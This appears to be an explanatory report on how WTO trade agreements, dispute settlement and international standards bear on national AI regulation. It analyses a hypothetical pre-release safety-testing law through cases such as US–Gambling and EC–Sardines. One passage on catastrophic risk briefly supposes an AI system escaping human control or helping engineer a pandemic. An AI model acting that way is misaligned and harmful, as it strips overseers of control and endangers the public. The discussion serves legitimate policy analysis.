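# Trade agreements, trade bodies and the governance of AI

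## What is a trade agreement, and how could one affect AI?

A trade agreement is a treaty in which governments accept limits on how they treat each other's goods and services. Early agreements dealt mostly with tariffs, which are taxes on imports. Later ones also cover more domestic rules, because a safety rule or licensing requirement can keep a foreign product out of a market as effectively as a tariff. These treaties cover several forms in which AI crosses borders: chips and servers, software inside cars and medical devices, and services sold online to customers in other countries.

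The World Trade Organization (WTO), an intergovernmental organisation in Geneva, administers the widest set of trade rules. All 166 members have accepted the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods; the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which covers services, including online ones; and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which covers product regulations, standards and testing. The WTO also settles disputes and gives governments a place to discuss new problems. Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala argued that this last role suits AI particularly well because the technology is complex, fast-changing and global. She made the argument in the foreword to *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a study by WTO staff. *Trading with Intelligence* also warns of fragmentation, in which governments write AI rules without coordinating and companies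 that sell abroad must satisfy many different sets of rules, with small companies suffering most.

A free trade agreement is a treaty between two or more economies that goes beyond their WTO commitments, usually by removing most tariffs between them and adding rules on other subjects. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, is one. A digital trade agreement, also called a digital economy agreement, deals only with digital trade and related matters, such as cross-border data flows. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed an early example, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, in 2020. Some WTO members also conclude plurilateral agreements among themselves when the whole membership cannot agree. Sixty-seven members have one on electronic commerce, but its place in the WTO is uncertain, and Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status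 of e-commerce deal* (July 2026) names four members that question it.

"Trade body" can mean an intergovernmental organisation such as the WTO, where governments negotiate legally binding obligations. It can also mean an industry association, whose members are companies and which can lobby governments or write voluntary codes but cannot bind any state. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) is an industry association. *Why the most-favoured nation principle matters for business* (ICC, 2025) makes the business case for a WTO rule and is typical of the papers such associations publish.

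### Two duties not to discriminate

Most-favoured-nation treatment is one of two duties found in most of trade law. Under Article I of the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1947), a government that grants "any advantage, favour, privilege or immunity" to a product from one country must grant it at once, and without conditions, to the like product from every other member. A government that requires safety tests for hospital scanners with built-in AI that flags tumours would break this rule if it excused Japanese scanners but not equivalent Korean ones.

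National treatment, in Article III, forbids a country from treating imported products worse than domestic ones. The same government would break this rule if it tested all foreign scanners but exempted domestic ones. Van den Bossche (2012), in *Principles of Non-Discrimination*, explains that most-favoured-nation treatment stops a country from discriminating between other countries, while national treatment stops it from discriminating against them.

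According to the WTO, the most-favoured-nation rule most helps countries with little bargaining power, which get the best terms anyone has negotiated. In March 2025 the ICC, citing the WTO, reported that over 80% of world trade in goods took place on most-favoured-nation terms. The figure predates the country-by-country tariffs the United States announced in April.

Free trade agreements depart from the most-favoured-nation rule, since the parties give each other better terms than they give outsiders. GATT permits this if the agreement frees substantially all trade between them. The most-favoured-nation and national treatment duties are both weaker for services. Members could list exceptions to most-favoured-nation treatment when they joined, and each owes national treatment only in the service sectors it has listed. A government may therefore have firmer duties on foreign scanners, which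 are goods, than on foreign chatbots supplied as a service.

### Regulations, standards and tests

Rules on AI safety often take the form of technical requirements. Trade lawyers describe these using everyday words with narrow meanings, defined in Annex 1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. A technical regulation is a document that lays down a product's characteristics, or the related processes and production methods, "with which compliance is mandatory". A standard covers the same kind of content and comes from a recognised body, but compliance is voluntary. Conformity assessment is any procedure for determining whether a product meets a technical regulation or standard, including sampling, testing, inspection, certification and the accreditation of laboratories that do this work.

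For the scanner, a law barring any device that misses more than a given share of tumours is a technical regulation. A published method for measuring that share, which manufacturers may use or ignore, is a standard. The laboratory's trial of the scanner on a set of test images is conformity assessment. A standard can become binding if a legislature writes it into law, and in everyday speech people call many binding rules "standards". WTO law distinguishes technical regulations from standards because it attaches different duties to each.

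Annex 1 also excludes services from the TBT Agreement. The agreement clearly covers AI inside a physical product, but a model that customers use over the internet may fall under GATS instead.

### Binding and cooperative wording

How strictly a treaty clause binds governments depends on its verbs. Clauses in the TBT Agreement range from firm obligations to encouragement. Under Article 2.1, members "shall ensure" that their technical regulations treat imports no less favourably than domestic products, so they must achieve that result. Under Article 6.3, they "are encouraged" to negotiate agreements on accepting each other's test results, and a government does not breach the agreement by never doing so.

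Many clauses fall between these two. The most common wording in newer agreements is "shall endeavour", which creates a duty to try. A government that honestly tries and fails has complied, so a complainant would have to show that it made no real attempt. The word "shall" does not by itself require a particular result. Under Article 2.7, members "shall give positive consideration" to accepting foreign regulations as equivalent to their own, so they must consider doing so but may still refuse. Negotiators can also write a firm obligation but exclude its chapter from the treaty's dispute procedure, so that the duty exists but no panel can rule on a breach.

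The difference is already visible in provisions that affect AI. *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) examined 16 agreements involving 50 countries and scored the breadth and legal depth of their AI-relevant rules. Clauses that protect cross-border data flows, or stop governments from requiring local data storage, were often binding. Clauses on open government data and domestic data infrastructure were weak and scattered. The agreements were converging faster in the topics they covered than in the strength of their commitments.

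### How governments enforce trade rules

Only governments can bring a WTO case, so an AI company that objects to a foreign rule must persuade its own government to act. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure. The complaining government first asks for consultations. If these fail to settle the matter within 60 days, it may request a panel, normally of three independent experts. The other government can block the request once. When the request comes up at a second meeting, the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO members, must set up the panel unless everyone present, including the complainant, agrees not to. According to an older WTO brochure, governments settled more than half of all disputes without a panel.

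A panel that finds a breach recommends that the losing government bring its measure into line with the agreement. The panel cannot strike down a law or award damages for past losses. The loser gets a "reasonable period" to comply, with a guideline maximum of 15 months. If it does not comply, the winner can negotiate compensation, which is voluntary, or ask for permission to retaliate by suspending trade benefits it owes the loser. The retaliation must be equal in value to the harm. It should start in the same sector, but if that would be impracticable or ineffective, it can move to other sectors or another agreement, so a dispute over software could lead to higher tariffs on unrelated goods. The WTO reported that members authorised the European Union (EU) to take such countermeasures against the United States in a dispute over olives.

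Settling a dispute this way is slow. The target is nine months from the creation of a panel to the adoption of its report, or twelve with an appeal. In China's complaint against the United States over clean-energy tax credits, the report came about 16 months after the panel was created and 22 months after the complaint.

Every step after the panel's report depends on the Dispute Settlement Body adopting it, and the system has broken down at that stage. A losing government may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven people, three of whom hear each case. Appointing them requires consensus, so any WTO member can block an appointment, and the United States has done so for years. In December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS),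 states that since then the WTO has no longer guaranteed access to binding, two-stage dispute settlement.

Governments can still appeal a panel report, although the appeals tribunal has no judges to hear the case. Under Article 16.4 of the dispute rules, members cannot consider a panel report for adoption until any appeal is complete, so a government can suspend a case indefinitely by appealing. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

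The Chinese complaint about US tax credits ended this way. The credits, part of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, paid a bonus to energy projects that used American steel and components. According to Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026), the United States did not contest the breaches and relied only on an exception for public morals, which the panel rejected on 30 January 2026. The United States appealed on 23 February. Naidu, who works for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, concludes that the United States faces no pressure to comply.

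Some governments have set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Since 2020, its members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators drawn from a pool of ten, whose decisions bind both sides. In September 2026 Cambodia became the 62nd WTO member to join, and the group now accounts for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU belong to it. The United States and India are not among the signatories to a March statement by the WTO Members participating in the MPIA (2026). *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that if either side of a dispute is outside the arrangement, an appeal can still go to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear it, leaving the dispute unresolved. An appeal over an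 AI rule would therefore end in a binding decision if the dispute were between the EU and China, but might not if it were between the EU and the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

The WTO's Appellate Body does not look close to working again. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the body's vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States complains that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers by creating rights and obligations that members had never negotiated, and its delegation has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. A day of discussion on wider WTO reform at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March also produced no meaningful outcome, according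 to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expected the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years.

WTO obligations still apply, and panels continue to hear cases. Even an appealed report can lead the parties to negotiate, and a government that loses may choose to comply. Most free trade agreements also have their own panels that do not depend on the Appellate Body. But a WTO member outside the MPIA can now keep an unlawful measure without facing authorised retaliation.

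### Four routes from trade rules to AI

Trade rules can limit domestic regulation. A government that writes a technical regulation for AI products must not discriminate by country of origin. Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement also forbids it from restricting trade more than is necessary for a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security. Some newer agreements add specific prohibitions. Source-code clauses, for example, forbid governments from demanding access to a program's source code as a condition of its sale or use.

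Trade agreements can give weight to international standards. Article 2.4 requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulations' purpose. A regulation that follows such a standard in pursuit of one of the objectives named in the agreement is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a challenger can rebut that presumption.

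Trade agreements can create cooperation between regulators. WTO members must notify each other of many draft technical regulations, allow time for comments and explain their reasons on request. Free trade and digital trade agreements often also commit governments to consult each other, share information or align their rules. Some governments also accept each other's test results or certificates.

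A trade agreement can make market access conditional on conduct by reserving its benefits for parties that meet certain commitments. A government can also act alone by raising tariffs on countries whose practices it opposes. The United States, for example, has placed an extra 12.5% duty on many Brazilian products after an investigation into forced labour. Brazil considers the duty a breach of WTO law and asked for a dispute panel in November 2026.

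## How would WTO law judge a national AI rule?

Suppose a country passes a law on general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power must pass a safety test before it can be released in that country. Only laboratories accredited there may run the test. Domestic and foreign developers face the same requirement. A foreign developer has already tested its model at home. It objects to the law, and its government complains to the WTO.

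A panel would first decide which WTO agreement applies to the rule. It would then look for a breach and, if it found one, consider whether an exception excuses it.

### Is a model a good or a service?

If a manufacturer builds the model into a household robot and exports the robot, the TBT Agreement applies, because it covers all products. The safety level the robot must reach would be a technical regulation, and the laboratory test would be conformity assessment.

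A customer who uses the same model through a website buys a service. Irion (2021), in *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, a study for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, concluded that the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) already covers cross-border trade in AI-powered digital services. Article I of GATS classifies services trade by how the supplier reaches the customer. When users in one country query a developer's servers in another, the developer is engaged in cross-border supply, or mode 1. If the developer opens a subsidiary in the regulating country and sells from there, it supplies through a commercial presence, or mode 3. Governments can make different commitments for each mode.

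Some ways of supplying AI fit neither agreement well. A developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The user keeps a copy, as with a good, but nothing physical crosses the border. A robot may handle simple commands on its own chip and send harder ones to a larger model online.

Lawyers argue over whether an AI model is a good or a service because the answer affects which WTO duties apply. The duties in the TBT Agreement apply to every product, while the main GATS duties apply only in sectors that a government has agreed to open. A complainant will therefore often prefer to call the model a good, and a government that has opened few service sectors will prefer to call it a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* (2026), an article in the Journal of World Trade, describes the classification as a strategic choice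 and argues that a general "goods" label is untenable. da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, lists whether AI fits the TBT framework among the open challenges. Governments have already notified AI measures to the WTO's TBT committee, but this does not settle the question, since a government may notify a rule as a precaution.

AI products are unlikely to escape WTO law. *The WTO Disciplines and Trade in Products Powered by Artificial Intelligence* argues that neither the use of AI nor the split between goods and services exempts them. WTO rules can apply to AI and still suit it poorly, and *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues that the existing agreements cope badly with a technology that cuts across sectors. In a 1997 dispute over bananas, the Appellate Body accepted that one measure can fall under both GATT and GATS, so a testing law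 that covers robots and chatbots could be subject to both.

### The test as a rule on goods

The law makes no mention of where a model comes from, but it could still breach Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, the duty not to discriminate, because panels also look at effects. Suppose every model above the computing threshold is foreign, while the best domestic model is just below it. In a 2012 case about a US ban on flavoured cigarettes, the Appellate Body held that a worse effect on imports does not breach Article 2.1 if it stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The United States lost because it had banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol ones, which came mostly from American factories. The government in the AI case would need evidence that computing power is a reasonably good indicator of danger. Records showing that officials had moved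 the threshold to spare a local company would seriously weaken its defence.

Safety is a legitimate objective under Article 2.2, so the argument would be about whether the requirement is needlessly restrictive, given "the risks non-fulfilment would create". A panel would examine how much the test contributes to safety, how much it restricts trade, and how serious the harm would be if the government did nothing. It would then compare the test with less restrictive alternatives. The complaining government has to show that the requirement is needlessly restrictive, which helps the regulator. *Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement*, an article in the Global Trade and Customs Journal, singles out the phrase about the risks of non-fulfilment for critical analysis. The phrase matters particularly for AI because a government worried about catastrophe bases its case more on the size of the possible harm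 than on its frequency.

Article 2.2 also lists what a government should consider when it assesses those risks, including "available scientific and technical information" and the product's intended end-uses. The word "available" gives governments some room to act before the science is complete. But under Article 2.3, a government may not keep a technical regulation if circumstances change and a less restrictive one would now be enough. A computing threshold can become outdated quickly, so a law with no procedure for revising it becomes harder to defend each year. Article 2.4, on international standards, would also apply if a relevant standard existed.

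The requirement to use a domestic laboratory falls under Article 5, and it is the weakest part of the law. Conformity assessment must not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that products meet its requirements. Foreign suppliers must have access to the test on terms no less favourable than domestic suppliers get in a comparable situation. The article then goes into detail, and several of its provisions suit AI surprisingly well:

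- The laboratory must test foreign products as quickly as possible, and in no less favourable an order than domestic ones.
- It may request only the information it needs to assess conformity and calculate fees, and it must protect confidential information. A developer would care about this if it had to hand over its weights.
- The government must not site test facilities where they cause applicants unnecessary inconvenience.
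- When a supplier modifies a product, the new assessment may cover only what is necessary to check that the product still complies. Since developers update models often, a law that demanded the full test after every update would be vulnerable.

Article 6.1 also requires governments to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. The importing government can demand proof that a foreign laboratory is competent, and it can accept results only from laboratories that the exporting government has designated. It might also argue that AI testing is so new that no foreign laboratory has yet proved itself. But the law in the example bars all foreign results without review, which would be hard to reconcile with a duty to accept them whenever possible.

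### The test as a rule on services

If the model is a service, the outcome depends on what the country has promised in its schedule, the document in which each WTO member lists which service sectors it has opened, for which modes of supply, and with what limits. If the country never listed the relevant sector, Articles XVI and XVII impose almost no obligations. The government would still have to give most-favoured-nation treatment, so it could not excuse one country's models from the test and not another's unless it had listed an exemption.

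No services schedule from the 1990s has an entry for general-purpose AI, so a complainant would probably rely on a commitment on data processing. The government might reply that a user who asks the model to interpret a blood test is buying a medical service, which it never agreed to open to foreign suppliers. Old commitments can still cover new technology. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered electronic distribution.

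Some governments may have promised more than they realise. *Data-Driven Platform as Service* notes that negotiators in the early 1990s considered cross-border supply insignificant or even irrelevant in most service sectors. Perhaps for that reason they were relaxed about it, and roughly 30% of members' market access commitments for cross-border supply carry no limitations.

Where the country has made a full commitment, Article XVI forbids six kinds of market access limit, including caps on the number of suppliers or the quantity of service output. A safety test is not obviously a cap, since any number of models can pass. But in *US–Gambling*, a 2005 ruling on American laws against online betting, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a complete ban on a service amounts to a "zero quota" even if the law contains no number. The judges declined to draw a general line between limits on quantity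 and rules on quality.

Critics thought this stretched Article XVI too far. In *United States*, a legal commentary on the case, Ortino questioned whether the article covers measures that merely have the same effect as a quota. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, warned that the ruling exposed a broad range of ordinary regulations to challenge, and quoted the law professor Steve Charnovitz, who called it "a terrible precedent". Whether the AI test counted as a quota would depend largely on how the system ran in practice. If the country accredited one laboratory that could test only two models a year, a complainant could plausibly call that a quota. If the laboratories had enough capacity and published their pass mark, the test would look much more like a rule on quality.

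A government can breach Article XVII, on national treatment, by applying identical rules to everyone if those rules alter the conditions of competition to the disadvantage of foreign suppliers. In the example, a domestic developer tests its model once, close to home, while a foreign developer that has already tested its model must test it again in another country. The government could cite a footnote to Article XVII, under which members need not compensate for competitive disadvantages that come from a service's foreign character. That defence looks weak here, since the developer must repeat the test because the law doesn't recognise foreign results, not because of distance or language.

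Article VI covers domestic regulation such as licences and technical standards. In sectors it has opened, a government must administer its rules reasonably and impartially and decide applications within a reasonable time. Article VI:5 adds a form of necessity test. A complainant must prove that the requirement nullifies or impairs the country's commitments and that it fails at least one of the stated criteria, such as being no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. The complainant must also prove that nobody could reasonably have expected the requirement from that country when it made its commitments. An AI safety test would probably count as unexpected, though the government could answer that everyone expected it to regulate dangerous technology of some kind.

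A group of members has since agreed to more detailed rules in the WTO's *Declaration on the Conclusion of Negotiations on Services Domestic Regulation* (2021), which commits them to objective and transparent criteria, reasonable fees, impartial procedures and regulators that decide independently of any supplier. It would be an obvious problem if a laboratory that decided which AI models to authorise took instructions from a domestic AI company. The rules contain no general necessity test. The WTO (2024) describes them as largely procedural and counts 71 participating governments, which account for 92.5% of world services trade. The rules bind only members that write them into their schedules. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *WTO plurilateral Joint Initiative on Services Domestic Regulation*, 49 of 72 participants have become legally bound since February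 2024.

### The exceptions and the gambling case

A government that breaches one of these duties can still win if an exception applies. Article XX of GATT and Article XIV of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) both permit measures "necessary" to protect public morals or human life and health, among other aims. GATS also covers public order, but only where there is "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Both agreements have separate exceptions for essential security interests. The TBT Agreement has no comparable list of exceptions, so a government facing a claim under it must justify its rule within Articles 2 and 5.

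A measure must pass two tests to qualify for a general exception. It must fit one of the listed aims, and the government must then apply it without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and without using it as a disguised restriction on trade. Lawyers call the second test the chapeau because it stands at the head of the article. *US–Gambling* shows how both tests apply to an online service.

Antigua and Barbuda had developed an internet gambling industry to replace declining tourism revenue (Antigua News, 2023). In 2003 it brought a WTO complaint against three US federal laws that prohibited remote betting. The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" in its schedule of commitments. It denied that this covered gambling, but the panel and the Appellate Body found that it did. *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009) treats the case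 as an example of a market access commitment with unexpected and undesirable consequences. A government that once made an open-ended commitment on data processing could similarly find that it covers AI.

Since the ban was a zero quota, the United States had to show that the ban was necessary. The Appellate Body said that judging necessity involves weighing several factors. A panel starts with the importance of the interest at stake, then considers how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. The panel also compares the measure with any alternative that the complainant proposes. An alternative counts only if the government can carry it out without prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties and still achieve its chosen level of protection.

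The burden of proof moves between the parties. The defending government must first produce enough evidence that its measure is necessary. "Necessary" here means closer to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution". If the complainant then names an alternative, the government must explain why it would not work, but it does not have to rule out every possible alternative in advance.

The panel accepted that remote gambling created particular risks of money laundering, fraud, addiction and underage betting, because transactions were fast, anonymous and international. It still found the ban unnecessary because it thought the United States should have negotiated with Antigua first. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because talks have an uncertain result, so a panel cannot compare them with a law. Antigua had proposed no other alternative that the panel accepted as relevant, so the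 ban passed the necessity test.

The United States lost under the chapeau because it failed to show that its ban applied equally to domestic and foreign suppliers of remote betting on horse races. Another federal law appeared to let American companies take such bets. The panel had also doubted that the United States enforced its ban even-handedly, citing five cases of prosecution or non-prosecution, but the Appellate Body found these too few without evidence of the wider pattern. A government that tests foreign AI models but exempts a national champion, or models built for its own ministries and later sold to the public, would risk losing for much the same reason as the United States.

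The ruling did little for Antigua. The WTO authorised it to suspend $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights, according to Wohl. Antigua had sought this remedy because, as ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains, ordinary sanctions would have hurt its own economy and barely touched the United States. Meanwhile, the United States negotiated to withdraw its commitment on gambling. Under GATS Article XXI, a member can change its schedule after three years if it offers affected members compensation, with arbitration if they cannot agree. In December 2023 Antigua News reported that the United States had still paid nothing, and USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* lists the dispute as pending. A small country that tests foreign AI models could face a complaint from a large economy whose retaliation would hurt it far more than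 Antigua's could hurt the United States.

### Could uncertain evidence of catastrophe be enough?

The gambling ban addressed harms that had already happened many times. A government that tests AI models for catastrophic risk may be trying to prevent something that has never happened, such as an engineered pandemic started with the help of a model, or the loss of human control over an AI system.

The importance of the interest favours the government. In *US–Gambling* the panel called the interests behind the ban "vital and important in the highest degree", words the Appellate Body had used for protecting human life from asbestos. Preventing mass death would rank at least as high. The government's right to choose its own level of protection also helps its case. If it wants a near-zero risk of catastrophe, incident reports afterwards are a poor substitute for testing before release, especially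 when a developer publishes a model's weights and cannot take them back.

Under the case law, a government does not need scientific consensus either. In the asbestos dispute, the Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific view from qualified and respected sources. In a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, it accepted that a government could show a measure's contribution to its goal through qualitative reasoning, based on hypotheses supported by sufficient evidence. Both rulings help a government that is regulating a risk with no accident statistics.

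A complainant would reply that necessity is an objective standard, so a panel need not accept a government's own description of the danger. The complainant would also cite the one concern that failed in the gambling case. The United States argued that remote betting was vulnerable to organised crime, but the panel wanted "concrete evidence" that it was more vulnerable than the kinds of gambling the United States already regulated less strictly. By analogy, a government would need to show what a large AI model adds to the danger from search engines, textbooks and smaller models that the government does not test.

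The complainant could also argue that a test that cannot detect a dangerous model does little to prevent a catastrophe, however terrible the catastrophe would be. A wider worry is precedent. If a government could justify any restriction by describing a remote disaster, the necessity requirement would no longer limit restrictions, and protectionists could use the same argument. The WTO's separate agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets governments act provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient, but it also requires them to base their measures on formal risk assessments. The TBT Agreement and GATS have no such provisional clause, and a complainant could argue that negotiators left it out on purpose. The government could reply that they also left out the stricter requirement for a risk assessment.

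The government probably has the stronger argument when it tests for a specific danger that it can describe and measure, such as whether a model gives a novice useful help in making a pathogen. A test for whether a model might escape human control would be harder to defend, because the government would need to show that the test can detect such a tendency. In both cases, the requirement to use a domestic laboratory is a separate problem. Even if catastrophe were certain without testing, that would not explain why an equally competent foreign laboratory could not run the test. Unlike Antigua, a well-advised complainant would propose that alternative at once.

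### Which versions of the rule are safest?

The government could reduce its legal risk a great deal by changing who may run the test, and without lowering the pass mark.

| Version of the rule | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Developers publish safety results and report incidents, but need no approval before release | Low, since the rule holds up little trade |
| Any laboratory, domestic or foreign, may run the test if it meets published criteria | Fairly low, if the government can show that the test improves safety |
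| Only domestic laboratories may run the test | High for goods, and high for services in sectors the country has opened |
| No developer may release a model above the threshold | High, though a ban can pass the necessity test, as in *US–Gambling* |

The second version is the best choice for a government that wants real control over releases. The government could let a domestic laboratory test a model at the developer's own site, or accept a foreign laboratory's results after checking its methods. If some tests involve secret information that it cannot share with a laboratory abroad, such as information about weapons, it could reserve only the secret part for its own laboratory and accept foreign results for the rest. A complainant would then have much less to challenge, and the government would have a reason for the restriction unrelated to protecting local business.

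Article 2.8 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to regulate by performance rather than design wherever appropriate. A rule that a model must not give usable instructions for a nerve agent is therefore easier to defend than one that prescribes how developers must build the model. A government can still use computing power to decide which models need testing, but it should record why it chose the threshold, review it on a fixed schedule, and let developers show that a model above it is harmless. Domestic models should face the same test, with no exemptions. The government should also record which less restrictive options it considered and why they would not give the protection it wanted, because a panel may ask for this.

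Before drafting a rule for online models, officials should read their country's GATS schedule. A country that has opened no relevant sector has a wide choice of designs. One with a full commitment on data processing should either use the second version or start changing its schedule, which is slow and may require trade concessions in return. If the test requires developers to disclose source code, the government must also check its newer trade agreements, some of which restrict such demands.

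## Which technical standards does trade law back, and who writes them for AI?

Technical standards are voluntary, but a government that ignores them may breach Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, which requires product regulations to be based on international standards. The article, as set out in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, also covers unfinished standards whose completion is "imminent". It lets governments set aside a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate, for reasons such as "fundamental technological problems". Article 5.4 creates a similar duty for conformity assessment, so an international guide on how to test AI could matter as much as one on how to build it.

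Article 2.5 presumes that a rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it is "in accordance with" an international standard. This is a stricter test than Article 2.4, which requires only that the standard serve "as a basis for" the rule. A rule can therefore satisfy Article 2.4 without qualifying for the presumption. The presumption also does not protect a rule against a claim of discrimination.

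Standards carry less weight for an online model that counts as a service. When panels judge a government's licensing and technical rules under GATS Article VI:5, they must take account of the international standards that government applies. The article does not require the government to apply such standards.

### The sardines case

Peru used Article 2.4 to defeat an EU rule in 2002. The rule let companies sell only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, as preserved sardines. Peru exported a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. A 1978 standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food-standards body set up by two United Nations agencies, covered both fish and 19 other species. It allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines" for all of them except *Sardina pilchardus*.

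The EU first argued that Article 2.4 did not cover its 1989 regulation because the article applied only to new ones. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed and read the article as a continuing obligation, because otherwise a government could avoid any future standard by legislating early. A country that passes an AI law now may therefore have to defend it against a standard adopted years later.

The EU also argued that its rule had a "rational relationship" with the Codex standard because it used the paragraph that reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*. The WTO Appellate Body required a much closer connection. It declined to define "as a basis for" in general, but held that a standard cannot be the basis for a rule that contradicts it. It also held that a government must use every part of the standard relevant to its rule. The EU replied that the paragraph on other species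 was irrelevant because its regulation dealt with only one. The judges rejected this argument, comparing it to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.

The EU did win one point that helps regulators. The panel had required it to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate. According to USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines*, a US government summary, the Appellate Body reversed this and made Peru prove that the standard was both effective and appropriate. The panel had said that effectiveness concerns a method's results and appropriateness concerns its nature. Peru still won, because the evidence did not show that consumers in most EU countries had always taken "sardines" to mean only the European fish. The EU changed its labelling rule in 2003.

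### Which bodies count as international

Trade law backs a standard only if the right kind of body approved it. In *US–Tuna II*, decided in 2012, Mexico challenged the US conditions for labeling tuna "dolphin-safe". It argued that the United States should have used the definition in the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, a treaty both countries had joined.

The WTO Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from an international standardising body, meaning one that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The first requirement is fairly easy to meet. Standardisation need not be the body's main function, and the body may have written only one standard, but WTO members must at least have reason to expect that it does such work. The dolphin programme in Mexico's case failed the openness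 requirement because a new country could join only by invitation, and the existing parties had to agree on each invitation by consensus. The United States therefore did not have to use the programme's definition, though it lost the case on discrimination.

The ruling also gave new importance to a decision from 2000 in which the WTO's TBT Committee, where all members sit, listed six principles for writing international standards. The panel in the sardines case had treated the decision as a mere statement of policy. In *US–Tuna II* the Appellate Body treated it as a later agreement among members on how to interpret the treaty. Locks (2023), in *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee*, a presentation by a lawyer at the WTO Secretariat, explained the Six Principles:

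- **Transparency:** the body publishes its work programme and proposals, and allows enough time for comments.
- **Openness:** all WTO members can take part at every stage.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process favours no country, region or supplier, and seeks consensus.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific developments, do not harm competition or innovation, and specify performance where possible.
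- **Coherence:** bodies cooperate to avoid duplicating each other's standards.
- **Development dimension:** the body helps developing countries take part and considers the constraints they face.

The principles leave open whether a standard needs consensus to qualify. In the sardines case the Appellate Body held that it does not, because the treaty's drafters had deliberately left consensus out of their definition. In *US–Tuna II* it said it did not need to decide the point. A government facing an AI standard adopted by a narrow vote could therefore try to reopen the question.

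### Would it help to name a body for AI?

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, usually called the SPS Agreement, avoids most arguments about which bodies' standards count by naming Codex for food safety and two other bodies for animal and plant health. The agreement presumes that a food rule is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. A government may choose stricter protection, but it needs a scientific justification or a risk assessment.

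The TBT Agreement covers almost every other product but does not name a standards body, and WTO members have disagreed for years about which bodies' standards count as international. The United States argues that any organisation that follows the Six Principles should qualify, which would include American ones with worldwide membership. The EU has tended to favour the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose members are countries or their national standards bodies. Governments can settle the question between themselves in other treaties. The EU–Japan trade agreement of 2018, for example, lists ISO, the IEC and the ITU among the sources of relevant international standards.

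If the WTO named a body for AI, a complainant would no longer have to prove that the body was international, and developers would have a better idea of which standards future laws would use. But it would also make the body's decisions more political. In 1995, the year the SPS Agreement took effect, Codex approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, during a transatlantic dispute over the hormones. In 2012 it approved limits for ractopamine, another growth drug for livestock, by 69 votes to 67. Governments cast those votes, but ISO's members are national standards organisations, many of them private, so naming ISO would give legal weight to decisions made by people who aren't accountable to voters.

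It may also be too early to name a standards body. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes wide agreement that standards matter for the safety of the most advanced AI, but finds that it is often unclear what people mean by "standards" or which type they need. AI companies and government AI safety institutes have much of the practical experience in testing such models. A named body that didn't involve them could publish standards that had strong legal backing but were technically out of date.

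WTO members would also have to decide whether to copy the SPS Agreement's requirement for a risk assessment, which would be hard to meet for a catastrophe that has never happened. Naming a body would make more sense if members left out that requirement and waited until the body had published safety tests that specialists trusted.

### The committees at work

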